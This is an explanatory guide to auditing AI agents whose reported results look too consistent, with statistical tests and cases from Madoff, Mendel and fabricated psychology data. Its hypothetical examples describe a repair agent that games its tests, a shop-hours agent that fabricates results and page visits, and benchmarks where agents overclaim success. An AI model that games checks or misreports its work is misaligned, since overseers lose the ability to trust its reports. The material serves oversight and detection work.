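# Auditing AI agents' work when the results look too consistent

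## Why results can be too good or too even

Auditing an AI agent's work means checking whether the agent, a program that carries out many steps with little supervision, did what it reported. Most checks start from a bad result, such as a complaint, a failed test or a missed deadline. Good results can also call for an audit when they are better or steadier than honest work of that kind could produce. The standard example is Bernard Madoff, a New York stockbroker who told investors for years that he was trading their money at a steady profit. He was running the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud in which the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' money.

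### Madoff's reported returns

Harry Markopolos, a portfolio manager at a Boston firm that traded options, came across the returns around the end of 1999, when colleagues asked him to copy Madoff's strategy. He worked from a one-page marketing sheet for a fund that placed its money with an unnamed "Manager B". In May 2000 he took his analysis to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The SEC's *Requested Files* (2001) contain the copy that he emailed the following March. Over the 87 months from January 1993 to March 2000, Madoff reported a loss in three, the worst of them 1.44%. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell in 26 of the same months. (Markopolos later told Congress 28, but his own monthly table supports 26.)

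The yearly figures were just as smooth. Markopolos compared them with the index and with Gateway, a public fund that also held shares and traded options on them.

| Year | Madoff (%) | Gateway (%) | S&P 500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 14.6 | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| 1994 | 13.1 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| 1995 | 16.7 | 11.0 | 37.6 |
| 1996 | 16.0 | 10.8 | 23.0 |
| 1997 | 16.5 | 12.0 | 33.4 |
| 1998 | 15.8 | 12.3 | 28.6 |
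| 1999 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 21.0 |

The pattern continued to the end. Sherwood News counted 198 positive months out of 215 for Fairfield Sentry, the largest of the "feeder" funds that passed their clients' money to Madoff.

Madoff called his method a split-strike conversion. He claimed to buy 30 to 35 large shares that together tracked the S&P 100, a narrower index than the S&P 500. He also claimed to buy put options, which pay out when the index falls below a set level, and to sell call options, which bring in a fee but give away any gain above a set level. Such a portfolio still rises and falls with the market, but within a narrower band. Markopolos had run a similar product, and it lost money in bad months.

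Madoff's returns barely moved with the market. Their correlation with the S&P 500 was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means that two series move in step and 0 means that they are unrelated. Markopolos (2009), in *Testimony of Harry Markopolos, CFA, CFE*, told Congress that he would have accepted anything between 0.3 and 0.6. In August 1998 the index fell 14.58%, while Madoff reported a gain of 0.30%. His returns were even harder to believe because he held so few stocks. With 33 equal holdings, the collapse of a single company would have cost the portfolio about 3% in a month, twice the worst loss Madoff reported in seven years.

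Markopolos also asked whether the market was big enough for the trades. Madoff's strategy needed calls and puts that each covered the full value of the shares, and Markopolos estimated that it held between $3 billion and more than $7 billion. On 2 May 2000 all the outstanding calls on the index at the Chicago exchange covered about $7.9 billion. Madoff would have needed more than a third of them at the low estimate and nearly all of them at the high one, and other traders would have noticed even the smaller amount. However, an article on Fairfield Sentry among the SEC exhibits reported that the strategy claimed to rely almost entirely on privately dealt options, which an exchange's count leaves out. That leaves a gap in this argument, though not in the argument from the missing correlation.

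All this ruled out the strategy as Madoff described it but did not show what he was doing instead, and Markopolos did not then claim to know. His submission offered three possibilities: great talent or luck, real returns from some process other than the advertised one, or a Ponzi scheme. He wrote that he had "no hard evidence of fraud, just suspicions". He was much firmer in his testimony nine years later, saying he had proved the fraud in under four hours, but he conceded that in 2000 and 2001 he could not tell a Ponzi scheme from front-running, the illegal practice of trading ahead of one's own customers' orders. He still gave front-running a slight chance in a November 2005 message, which is included in a thread of SEC emails (Lamore, 2005, in *RE*).

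The SEC dismissed the first two versions of Markopolos's complaint about Madoff and opened an investigation only on the third, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation*. It did not stop the scheme. Markopolos said at the hearing published as the House Committee on Financial Services' *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (2009) that the scheme grew from at most $7 billion in May 2000 to $50 billion.

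### Two signals

Madoff's returns varied too little, and they were too high for the method he claimed to use. These are separate faults. Institutional Investor's May 2001 article *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* reported that traders and fund managers questioned the consistency of the returns, though not necessarily their level.

The actuary Forray (2009), in *The Rat Without a Tail*, measured both the evenness and the level of Fairfield Sentry's returns between December 1990 and April 2007. The fund lost money in only 14 months, and always less than 1%, while the monthly returns of the S&P 100 ranged from -14.5% to +10.8%. Forray also estimated what such protection should have cost. Holding losses to about half a per cent a month takes expensive put options, and the calls that Madoff claimed to sell would not have covered their cost. By a standard pricing formula, the net cost should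 have been about 0.5% of the portfolio each month. The index returned 0.85% a month on average, which would have left about 0.35%, but Madoff reported 0.90%.

The 0.35% figure is theoretical and depends on the formula's assumptions, but Forray also compared Madoff's returns with those of a real fund that used the same strategy. That fund averaged 0.65% a month, and its returns swung more widely than Madoff's in both directions. Madoff claimed returns that were both higher and steadier than the fund's, although an investor would have had to give up some of one to get more of the other.

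Returns can be too good without being high. In Markopolos's table, Madoff earned less than the S&P 500, 15.6% a year against 19.6%, but that was still too good for a strategy that gives up part of its gains for safety. The number of losing months is also an imperfect measure of evenness, because it depends on the average return as well as the spread. Madoff's monthly returns averaged 1.24%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 0.83 percentage points. A bell-shaped distribution with those two values would fall below zero in about six months out of 87, so Madoff's three losing months are not very surprising given that average and spread. It is more surprising that a fund invested in shares had both.

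Both signals also apply to *delegated work*, meaning tasks that an AI agent carries out largely unsupervised and reports as finished. An auditor needs a *work stream*, which is a run of similar tasks done by one agent set-up, divided into *batches* such as one week's tasks. *Dispersion* is how much the results vary from batch to batch. The *ceiling* is the best result an honest worker could get, given the limits of the task, data or hardware. Suppose an agent reads scanned forms, 4% of which are illegible, so the ceiling is 96%. If it reports reading 99% of the forms correctly, its result is above the ceiling. If it reports exactly 91% every week, even though the scans are clean in some weeks and smudged in others, its results are below the ceiling but still too even.

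### Five explanations

Fraud is only one possible cause of results that look too good or too even. Suppose five agents doing ordinary work at one company each report success on 98% or 99% of their tasks every week for a quarter, when their manager had expected about 90%, with some variation from week to week.

An agent's results can look too good because its manager underestimated how accurate it would be. For example, an agent that copies figures from typed invoices into the accounts may make very few mistakes when the invoices all share one layout.

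Another agent answers customers' questions with a 99% success rate, but a routing rule sends angry customers and unusual cases to human staff before the agent sees them. The rate is accurate for the easy part of the job but is weak evidence of how the agent would handle the rest. Results can look too good because the tasks were easy or selected, even if the agent didn't select them.

A third agent translates product descriptions, and an automatic checker passes any text that is complete and in the right language. This measure is faulty because the score would be 99% whether the translations were excellent or dreadful.

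The company also has an agent that repairs software. A repair counts as a success when it passes a set of automated tests, but some of the agent's changes pass the tests without fixing the fault. This is called *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. It can happen without any plan to deceive. If the agent was rewarded in training for passing tests, or its instructions ask for that, it may pass them without making the program work, even though nobody intended this.

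The last agent has to confirm the opening hours of several hundred shops on the shops' own websites. It fabricates results, filling in likely hours and reporting visits to pages it never opened. Whether an AI system can do this "deliberately", as Madoff did, is a hard question, but an auditor can more easily distinguish real work aimed at the wrong target, which the repair agent did, from the shop agent's reports of work and evidence that don't exist.

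A figure favours one explanation over another only if the two would lead to different figures, and here all five explanations lead to 98% or 99%. To tell them apart, the manager needs to look at the invoices, the list of diverted customers, the checker's rules, the repaired program and the log of pages opened. More than one explanation can apply at once, since a lax checker will pass fabricated work as readily as honest work. The explanations also call for different responses, so a manager who treats such results as proof of cheating will wrongly shut down the invoice agent, which is the best worker of the five.

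Markopolos came across most of these explanations in Madoff's case. The first possibility he listed was talent. Investors had told him that Madoff booked only winning trades to their accounts and absorbed the losses himself, which would have made the record a selection of his trades. Markopolos also objected to how the marketing sheet presented the results, because its performance chart rose in a straight line where compounding returns should curve upwards. Front-running would have produced real profits by a method other than the advertised one, though Madoff would have known this, unlike the repair agent. Madoff had in fact fabricated the returns, but Markopolos could not have established that from the returns alone.

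### Why delegated AI work raises the problem

An organisation that employs people usually sees some of the work in progress and gets part of the evidence about it from other people, but with an AI agent it may have neither. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes two risks, compression and substitution. In compression, the system takes many steps but gives the user a short result, which can hide the step that mattered. In substitution, the system that did the work also writes the explanation, validation and statement of confidence that justify it. For example, the shop agent wrote both the list of opening hours and the assurance that it had checked them.

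Shi and DiFranzo also reviewed 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers, to see how much they disclosed about the systems around the agents. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37 documents, but only four clearly showed whether the validation of its work was independent of the agent. The documents were chosen for their technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and some controls may exist without having been published. Still, the review suggests that builders describe logging an agent's actions far more often than they describe independent checking.

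Madoff had the same arrangement. His own brokerage firm produced the trade tickets that investors took as confirmation of his trades. When a London fund asked to send in accountants from one of the large firms, it was told that only Madoff's brother could audit the performance, to preserve secrecy, according to Markopolos's submission in the SEC file. The fund invested more than $200 million anyway because the returns were so steady.

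Steady results thus led to trust when they should have prompted questions, and people who use AI may make the same mistake. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models users who keep delegating as long as enough of the output meets their standard, and who change course when they come to see the system as unreliable. The model is theoretical, not a study of real users. If it is roughly right, an agent whose reports never show a bad week will face less and less scrutiny, whatever the reason for its record.

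### Triggers, audits and the steps of the job

One remedy is to set a *trigger*, a rule fixed in advance that requires a *deep audit* when results cross a stated threshold. Crossing the threshold is a reason to look but proves nothing by itself. A deep audit is a full re-examination of a piece of work and its evidence, as opposed to reading the agent's report. For the shop agent, that would mean opening the websites.

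Two rates describe how well a trigger works. The *false alarm rate* is the share of honest work that it flags, and the *detection rate* is the share of faulty work that it flags. (For audits, the detection rate is the share of faulty work that they find.) If a company has 100 honest batches and 10 faulty ones, and its trigger flags 5 of the honest batches and 6 of the faulty ones, the false alarm rate is 5% and the detection rate is 60%. The chance that a flagged batch is faulty is a separate figure, in this case 6 in 11.

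The organisation first works out its *baseline*, the level and spread of results that honest work of this kind should show. It then checks each work stream for results that vary too little or exceed the ceiling, setting the thresholds so that an excellent agent does not trigger an alarm every week. When a trigger fires, someone carries out the deep audit, relying where possible on an *independent check*, a comparison with evidence that the agent neither produced nor could alter. The organisation also audits some work at random, because faulty work can look ordinary. Finally, it has to judge how useful its triggers remain if the agent can predict them and make faulty work resemble honest work, including its plausible flaws.

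## Working out how much honest work should vary

An auditor has to work out how much honest results would vary before calling a set of results too consistent. Some variation is due to chance. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model attempted the same task three times from an identical starting state, and its scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1. To set a baseline, the auditor has to estimate how much spread this variation in single tasks would produce across a whole batch.

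### What to record for each task

The auditor needs the outcome first, and the verdict should come from a check that the agent does not control.

Someone other than the agent should also estimate the task's difficulty, preferably before the result is in, because an agent that rates its own tasks can make any result look reasonable. People can sort tasks into levels, as Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) did in *HPCAgent-Bench* for a benchmark in which agents rewrite small programs, called kernels, to run faster. They put each kernel on one of three levels, from a single operation up to the scale of a full application.

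Other agents' results can serve the same purpose. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of computer-using agents that can interfere with each other, sorts tasks into easy, middle and hard thirds by how well other models did on them. This works only where the same tasks are hard for different models. Budanaz and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the results of the models they tested was 0.77 to 0.96 on simple loops, but only 0.10 to 0.71 on machine-learning kernels.

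The record should also show how many attempts the agent made, because retries change the spread of results. It should include how long the agent took and what it cost, which show whether the effort varied when the outcome did not. The auditor also notes the model version, instructions, tools, settings and harness (the software that connects the model to its tools and runs it step by step).

### The variance of a batch

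Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0. A task that succeeds with probability p then has an average score of p. Its score lies 1 − p above that average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. The variance is the average squared distance from the average, so for one task it is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

If the tasks succeed or fail independently of one another, their variances add up. The number of successes in a batch of n tasks therefore has the variance

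p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ).

Suppose a batch has 50 tasks and each succeeds 90% of the time. The agent will average 45 successes, with a variance of 50 × 0.09 = 4.5. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 2.1 tasks. Now suppose that 40 of the tasks are certain to succeed and the other 10 each have a 50% chance. The average is still 45, but the certain tasks contribute no variance and the others contribute 0.25 each, so the variance falls to 2.5 and the standard deviation to about 1.6. With 45 certain tasks and 5 impossible ones, an honest agent would score exactly 45 every time.

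Mixed difficulty always lowers the variance, by n times the variance of the probabilities. In the 40-and-10 batch, the average squared distance of the probabilities from 0.9 is 0.04, so the variance falls by 50 × 0.04 = 2, from 4.5 to 2.5.

An auditor who knows only the average success rate will expect too much variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent set-ups ten times each on the same 500 software repairs. One set-up solved 63.5% on average. If all the repairs had been equally hard, its success rate would have had a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points from run to run, but it was 1.1. An auditor who assumed equal difficulty would have found this ordinary agent suspiciously steady. In five identical runs of 32 test cases reported in *AgentLens* (2026), the agent passed 15 cases every time and failed one every time,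 so all the variation in passes came from the other 16.

The reduction holds only while the mix of tasks stays the same. Suppose each week's 50 tasks come at random from a large pool in which four-fifths are certain and one-fifth have even odds. Some weeks will have 6 uncertain tasks and others 14, and this variation adds the missing 2 back to the variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the two parts. *Prediction noise* comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, *data noise* comes from which questions are in the test, and the total variance is their sum.

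An auditor who has a difficulty estimate for every task can calculate the expected score and variance for each week's mix of tasks. This is more precise than using one average for all weeks, and it accounts for scores falling when tasks get harder. The form-reading agent showed no such drop, reporting 91% on both clean and smudged scans.

Chance has a large effect on results from small batches. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) includes two evaluations of the same model that differed by about 11 points on a 50-task test, but by only 0.3 to 3.7 points on most of the other tests. A manager who saw an agent's score drop 11 points in a week might look for a cause when the drop was due to chance.

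### What raises the spread

The formula assumes independent outcomes, but when one model does all the work, a single misunderstanding can cause many tasks to fail. In a batch of n equally hard tasks, if the outcomes of every pair have a correlation of r, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r. For 50 tasks, a correlation of just 0.02 almost doubles it, from 4.5 to 8.9. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) also uses a single correlation to represent errors shared by agents with the same base model and prompt, though its agents all work on one question.

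The evidence for shared errors is strong, but much of it concerns agents facing the same task. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), at least one of two agents failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of them. Some of those missions may just have been hard, since failures also coincided, though less strongly, when the two agents used models from different vendors. *CLASHarness* addresses this by comparing tasks of similar difficulty. For several leading models, failed checks still clustered within the easy and middle tasks, which suggests that some misunderstandings cause a whole task to fail.

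An auditor who counts checks instead of tasks will therefore underestimate the variance, possibly by a lot. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library, cites earlier work in which allowing for repeated samples of the same item more than tripled the standard error, and so raised the variance more than ninefold.

Results from different tasks can share a cause as simple as an expired password that stops a day's work. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a report on software for monitoring agents, lists a related problem in which the same unnecessary step recurs in thousands of separate runs.

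Graders add variation too. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) used a language model to judge agents' work. When the judge graded the same recorded runs three times, the success rates of two agents had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. Fresh runs of agents built on the same two models had standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points, so the judge alone produced a similar amount of variation.

An auditor who leaves out shared errors and grader noise will expect too little variation in honest work. The auditor will then raise fewer false alarms about even results, but fabricated results will pass more easily.

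### What lowers it without dishonesty

Retries often make results steadier. If the agent tries each of the 10 even-odds tasks in the batch up to three times and keeps the first success, each task succeeds 87.5% of the time. The batch average rises from 45 to 48.75, and the variance falls from 2.5 to 1.1. Retries can have the opposite effect on very hard tasks. If a task has a 10% chance of success on each try, three tries raise that chance to 27% and more than double the variance, from 0.09 to 0.20. The auditor therefore needs to know how many attempts were allowed and cannot assume that retries narrow the spread.

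Allowing several attempts can raise the success rate considerably. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34.4% of its repairs on the first attempt, but 52.9% when success on any of five attempts counted.

A script that restarts failed jobs can hide retries without anyone intending it. For each kernel, Budanaz and colleagues counted only the latest launch with a valid answer and that launch's costs. They published this rule, but a company's software may apply a similar one that the auditor doesn't know about.

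Selective reporting also narrows the spread. If an agent hands back every task it cannot finish and its weekly report covers only the rest, it can honestly report a 100% completion rate every week. The auditor should count all the tasks assigned to the agent, not just those in the report.

Reporting only the best of several runs makes results higher and steadier, like Madoff's reported returns, even though every run is real. If results follow a bell curve, the best of five runs will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and its standard deviation will be about two-thirds that of a single run. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) openly reports the best of several runs because it aims to find out whether agents can produce new scientific insights.

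Low-randomness settings are a weaker explanation for unusually consistent results. *Temperature* controls how random a model's choice of words is. Even at temperature 0, where the model should in theory always give the same answer, small differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic still make runs differ. Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature 0 never reduced the spread between runs and sometimes increased it.

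An agent that always answers the same question in the same way will still have results that vary from week to week if the questions change. Wang compared temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 on a code-reasoning test. The total noise was about the same at both, but at 0.2 less of it came from the models' answers and more from differences between questions.

### Twenty identical runs

Budanaz and colleagues measured how much the spread varies between tasks. They gave four kernels to two models at temperatures 1 and 0, and ran each combination 20 times. They measured each run's speedup, which is the original program's running time divided by the new one's. A speedup below 1 means the agent made the program slower. The table gives the spread as the standard deviation of the speedup's natural logarithm. A spread of 0.1 means runs typically differ from the average by about 10%, and 1.73 means they typically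 differ by a factor of more than five.

| Kernel | Model | Lowest, median and highest speedup at temperature 1 | Spread at temperature 1 | Spread at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kmp | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.51, 9.65, 99.5 | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| kmp | OSS-120B | 0.85, 2.22, 11.2 | 0.67 | 1.38 |
| addusxx_g | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.94, 5.82, 15.4 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| addusxx_g | OSS-120B | 0.98, 2.77, 3.22 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
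| scan_affine_decay | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.04, 0.99, 2.00 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| scan_affine_decay | OSS-120B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| gelu | Qwen3.8-27B | 1.07, 1.33, 1.45 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| gelu | OSS-120B | 0.71, 0.76, 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The same model's results could vary widely on one kernel and little on another. On kmp, a text-search program, Qwen3.8-27B's results at temperature 1 depended on which method it chose. Five runs used the textbook algorithm and had a median speedup of 0.90. Four others looked up several characters at a time and split the work between processor threads, and their median was 79.4. Results on gelu varied little, which the researchers attribute to the original program already running in parallel, leaving the agents only fine-tuning to do. In *Automating ML for Science*, gains from routine engineering also varied only modestly between runs, while gains that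 depended on an insight varied more.

Lowering the temperature to 0 narrowed the spread in four of the eight pairings, widened it in three and left it unchanged in one. The unchanged pairing is the most useful for an auditor because it shows that identical results can be real. OSS-120B got the same speedup, to two decimal places, in all 20 runs at temperature 1, and an external judge timed them. The effort still varied between runs, with a spread of 0.41 in the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

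Four kernels and two models are too few to show which pattern is usual, and the study measured speed, not success rates. It does show that an auditor cannot use the spread in results from one kind of task to judge another.

### Where a baseline can come from

**Repeated runs** are the most direct way to estimate how much honest work should vary. The organisation gives the same agent set-up the same tasks several times and estimates each task's success rate. The number of runs needed depends on the work. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, tracked the share of variation that comes from differences between tasks instead of between runs. Their estimate settled after 8 to 16 runs on structured tasks but took at least 32 on complex reasoning. Running each task many times leaves less money for different tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026)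 reports 52 runs of each pairing it tested, but covers only one coding task.

The organisation should keep the results of individual tasks, not just the total for each run. In Wang's example of five runs on 100 even-odds questions, a variance estimate from the five totals was about 500 times more variable than one from the individual answers. The observed p(1 − p) is on average too low when it comes from few runs, so the auditor corrects it by multiplying by 5/4 when there are five runs.

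However, repeated runs show how the agent behaves but don't establish whether it is honest. A repair agent that games its tests will probably do so on every rerun, so someone still has to audit a sample of the outcomes.

Planted tasks avoid that problem because the organisation already knows the right answers. It mixes them into the agent's ordinary work and checks the agent's results against those answers. The tasks have to resemble real ones in difficulty and form, or the success rate will be misleading. Planted tasks that share an accidental pattern can produce an equally false baseline. For example, Budanaz and colleagues used a kernel that searched for the first value above a threshold, and their generator of example inputs always put the only match in the same part of the data. Twelve final answers from agents that could read the generator searched that part first. These answers worked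 on every input the generator produced but failed when there was an earlier match.

**Audited past work** has the right mix of tasks because it is the work that the organisation gives out. If a deep audit of 100 randomly chosen past tasks finds 90 sound, the estimated success rate is between roughly 84% and 96%. The spread between batches is harder to estimate, and a standard deviation based on ten audited weeks could easily be off by a quarter. It is still useful to compare that figure with the one from the formula, because a much larger spread between real batches suggests shared errors that the formula left out. The audit should repeat any measurement that chance could affect. Budanaz and colleagues cite a re-evaluation of four benchmarks in which only 6.11% of the programs labelled as fast were significantly faster than the standard versions after 30 timings.

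Human work helps show which tasks are difficult and what a careful worker can achieve, but it is a poor guide to how much an agent's work should vary. Wang points out that people cannot forget their earlier thoughts, so nobody can rerun the same person on the same task. Giving the task to several people mixes the variation within each person with the differences between them. People and agents may also find different tasks hard.

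The agent's own reports are the most convenient source for estimating how much honest work should vary, but they are also the worst. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested agents built on 16 models. They claimed more success than they had achieved in 27.4% of runs under ordinary conditions, and in 61.4% when the test combined several hazards, such as tool faults and misleading instructions. These benchmark rates will not carry over directly to a company's work, but false claims affect both the average and the spread of reported results. If an agent that succeeds on 90% of 50 equal tasks reports half of its failures as successes, its apparent success rate rises to 95% and the variance in its number of successes falls from 4.5 to 2.4. A baseline built on those reports would make the false results look normal.

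### When an update voids the baseline

A baseline describes one set-up, and changing any part of that set-up can make the baseline useless. Bjarnason and colleagues tested the model Devstral-2 in two harnesses at the same temperature, and it solved 63.5% of the repairs in one and 34.9% in the other. Lowering the temperature of another model, DeepSWE-preview, from 1 to 0 without changing the harness cut its success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

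A stable success rate does not show that the baseline still holds. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), changing the harness reduced one model's rate of acting too early from 0.66 to 0.29 but introduced a 0.37 rate of not acting at all, so the overall failure rate hardly changed. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), by contrast, the mix of failures on phone tasks depended mainly on the model and stayed within a few percentage points across three harnesses. The two papers used different tasks, so an auditor should not assume that changing either the harness or the model is harmless.

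The expected spread can also change while the average stays the same. If an update changed the success rates from 90% on each of 50 tasks to those of the 40-and-10 batch, the new model's results would look suspiciously consistent against the old baseline.

The organisation needs to test again before relying on its baseline if the model version, harness, temperature, retry rule or grader changes, or if there is a lasting change in the kind of tasks. To prepare, it can keep a fixed set of reference tasks with independently checked outcomes, rerun them after each change and compare the old and new results task by task. If its supplier can update a model without changing the name, it should also rerun the tasks on a schedule.

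Small changes will still go undetected. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, at the typical spread in their data, detecting a 2-point difference with 80% probability takes about nine runs of the 500 tasks for each version, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Few organisations will pay for that after every update, so a new baseline should start with wider margins that narrow as audited results come in.

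## Testing for results that vary too little

Suppose an agent has finished 20 weekly batches of 50 tasks each. It reported 43 successes in one week, 44 in four weeks, 45 in nine, 46 in five and 47 in one. These counts have a variance of about 0.9. If every task had a 90% chance of success, the variance would be about 4.5. The auditor needs to know how often honest work would produce counts this even by chance.

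### The dispersion test

The dispersion test compares the two variances:

X² = (k − 1) × observed variance ÷ expected variance,

where k is the number of batches. If the batches are independent and the expected variance is right, X² roughly follows the chi-square distribution, which describes sums of squared random values from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The number of values in the sum is the *degrees of freedom*. Here it is 19, one fewer than the number of batches, because the auditor estimated the average from the same results. X² is on average equal to its degrees of freedom, so honest work should give about 19.

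Statisticians mostly use chi-square to look for results that vary more than chance would explain. An auditor looking for too little variation uses the lower tail. In the example, X² is 19 × 0.9 ÷ 4.5 = 3.8. Honest work would produce a value below 5.41 only 1 time in 1,000, and one as low as 3.8 about 7 times in 100,000.

That holds if the tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that each batch has 40 tasks the agent is certain to complete and 10 it has an even chance of completing. The expected variance is then 2.5, and X² for the same reports rises to 6.84. Honest work would produce results this consistent about once in 200 times, which is 70 times more often than if the tasks were equally hard. With an expected variance of 1.7, it would happen about once in 20 times, and few auditors would think that worth a deep audit.

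A small X² can therefore mean that the agent's results are too even or that the auditor expected too much variance. An auditor who is unsure how hard the tasks are should use the lowest variance that honest work could plausibly have, and check whether X² is still unusually small.

If the mix of tasks changes from week to week, the auditor calculates an expected count and a variance for each batch. X² is the sum of (observed − expected)² ÷ variance over the batches. It has k degrees of freedom because the expected counts come from the baseline rather than the results.

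The test needs a long record. This table shows how small the variance must be for honest work to have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing it.

| Batches | X² must be below | Observed variance must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 2% of expected |
| 10 | 1.15 | 13% of expected |
| 20 | 5.41 | 28% of expected |
| 51 | 24.67 | 49% of expected |

After five weeks, the test would detect only near-identical results, but after a year it can detect an agent whose variance is half what it should be.

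The chi-square approximation is poor when failures are rare. An honest agent with a 99% success rate will complete all 50 tasks in about 60% of its batches, so a few perfect weeks in a row mean little. The auditor can instead simulate thousands of honest records from the estimated success rates and count how many are as even as the real one.

### Mendel's peas

The best-known use of the lower tail is on Gregor Mendel's pea experiments, which founded genetics. *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (Fisher, 1936) found that his results fitted his theory too closely. In one experiment, Mendel expected three round seeds for every wrinkled one, which for 7,324 seeds means 5,493 round and 1,831 wrinkled. He counted 5,474 and 1,850. For counts like these, X² is the sum of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected, which comes to 0.26. Honest data would give 1 on average.

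One close fit means nothing, so Fisher added up the values for all the experiments.

| Experiments | Degrees of freedom | X² | Chance of so close a fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.14 | 5% |
| 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.17 | 26% |
| Two traits together | 8 | 2.81 | 6% |
| Ratios in egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.67 | 0.13% |
| Three traits together | 26 | 15.32 | 5% |
| Individual plants | 20 | 12.49 | 10% |
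| Total | 84 | 41.61 | 0.007% |

Only one of the six groups is very unusual by itself, but all six vary less than expected, and the chance of so little variation across all of them is 7 in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, simulated the experiments a million times and put the chance at about 2 in 100,000.

An auditor can add up work streams in the same way. Suppose ten streams run by one agent set-up each have an X² of 12 on 19 degrees of freedom. Honest work would produce a value that low in more than one stream in ten, but the chance of a total as low as 120 on 190 degrees of freedom is about 2 in 100,000. Adding the streams also magnifies any mistake in the baseline. If the true variance is only two-thirds of what the auditor assumed, honest work would give an average total of about 127, so 120 would be ordinary.

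Fisher also found results that matched a wrong prediction. Mendel expected two hybrids for every pure plant. To tell them apart, he grew ten offspring from each plant and counted it as pure if all ten showed the same form of the trait. A hybrid has a 5.6% chance of producing ten such offspring, so he should have mistaken some hybrids for pure plants. Out of 600 plants, he should have counted about 378 hybrids, but he reported 399, almost exactly the 400 he expected. Fisher put the chance of a deviation this large in Mendel's favor at 1 in 29, and at 1 in 444 when he included a later experiment with the same flaw.

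A result that matches a mistaken expectation is useful evidence because good work would not normally produce it. If a manager tells an agent to expect duplicates in 5% of customer records and the true figure is 8%, an honest count should come out near 8%. A report of 5% suggests that the agent worked from the instructions instead of the records.

Fisher concluded that most of the data "have been falsified so as to agree closely with Mendel's expectations". He suggested that an assistant who knew what results Mendel wanted might have done this, and he did not accuse Mendel himself.

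Pires and Branco proposed a more innocent cause. If Mendel repeated an experiment whenever its fit was among the worst 20%, and reported the better of the two runs, a fit as close as his would happen about a third of the time. They point out that Mendel mentioned further experiments without giving their results. But the one time Mendel said he had repeated an experiment because of a poor fit, he published both runs. The theory is plausible but unproven. Rerunning an agent's worst batches and keeping the better results would also make the results fit too closely.

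*Mendel* (Sussmilch, Ross and Reid, 2022) describes how pea geneticists have since taken opposite sides. One geneticist collected other breeders' results since 1927 and found that peas do not normally give such close ratios, which rules out a biological cause. He thought that Mendel had probably favoured his theory when classifying doubtful plants, or that an assistant had falsified some of the data. Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019) defended the data in *Mendel's pea crosses*. When they split some of Mendel's totals into smaller groups, down to the offspring of single plants, they often got larger values of X². The average for 27 of these comparisons was 0.90, close to the 1 that honest data should give.

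The dispute has lasted so long partly because nobody can go back and examine the plants. Mendel's laws were correct regardless, so results that vary too little do not prove that the conclusion is wrong.

### Fabricated psychology data

Simonsohn (2012), in *Just post it*, used excessive similarity between results to expose fabrication in two psychology papers, starting with only their published averages and standard deviations.

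In the first paper, Sanna and colleagues tested whether people behave more kindly when they are physically higher up. In one experiment, participants went up to a theatre stage, went down to the orchestra pit or stayed level, and then poured hot sauce for a stranger to eat. The three groups poured an average of 40, 86 and 66 grams respectively, but their standard deviations were all between 24.5 and 25.7 grams. With 15 people in each group, chance alone should make the standard deviations differ by several grams.

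Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times. He assumed that the true spread was the same in all three groups, which made similar observed spreads as likely as possible. Only 1.3% of the simulations produced spreads as similar as the published ones. When he simulated this experiment together with two others from the paper, only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers had spreads as similar as those published.

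The second paper, by Smeesters and a colleague, reported the average quiz scores of 12 groups. The theory predicted high scores for six groups and low scores for the other six. The six high averages fell between 11.43 and 12.07, and the six low ones between 9.07 and 9.78. Only 21 of 100,000 simulations produced averages this similar.

Before drawing conclusions, Simonsohn looked at other papers by the same researchers, compared their results with other people's studies and obtained the raw data. Smeesters told a university committee that he might have marked two quiz questions wrongly. Simonsohn pointed out that marking mistakes add random variation, so they could not explain why the results varied too little. An auditor can test an agent's explanation the same way, by asking whether it would increase or reduce the variation in the results.

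Someone inventing data has to get the relationships between measurements right as well as the measurements themselves. In another Smeesters study, people said how much they would pay for two similar T-shirts. Someone who offers a lot for one shirt will usually offer a lot for the other, but in the raw data the two prices had a correlation of −0.67. When Simonsohn ran the study himself, the correlation was 0.80.

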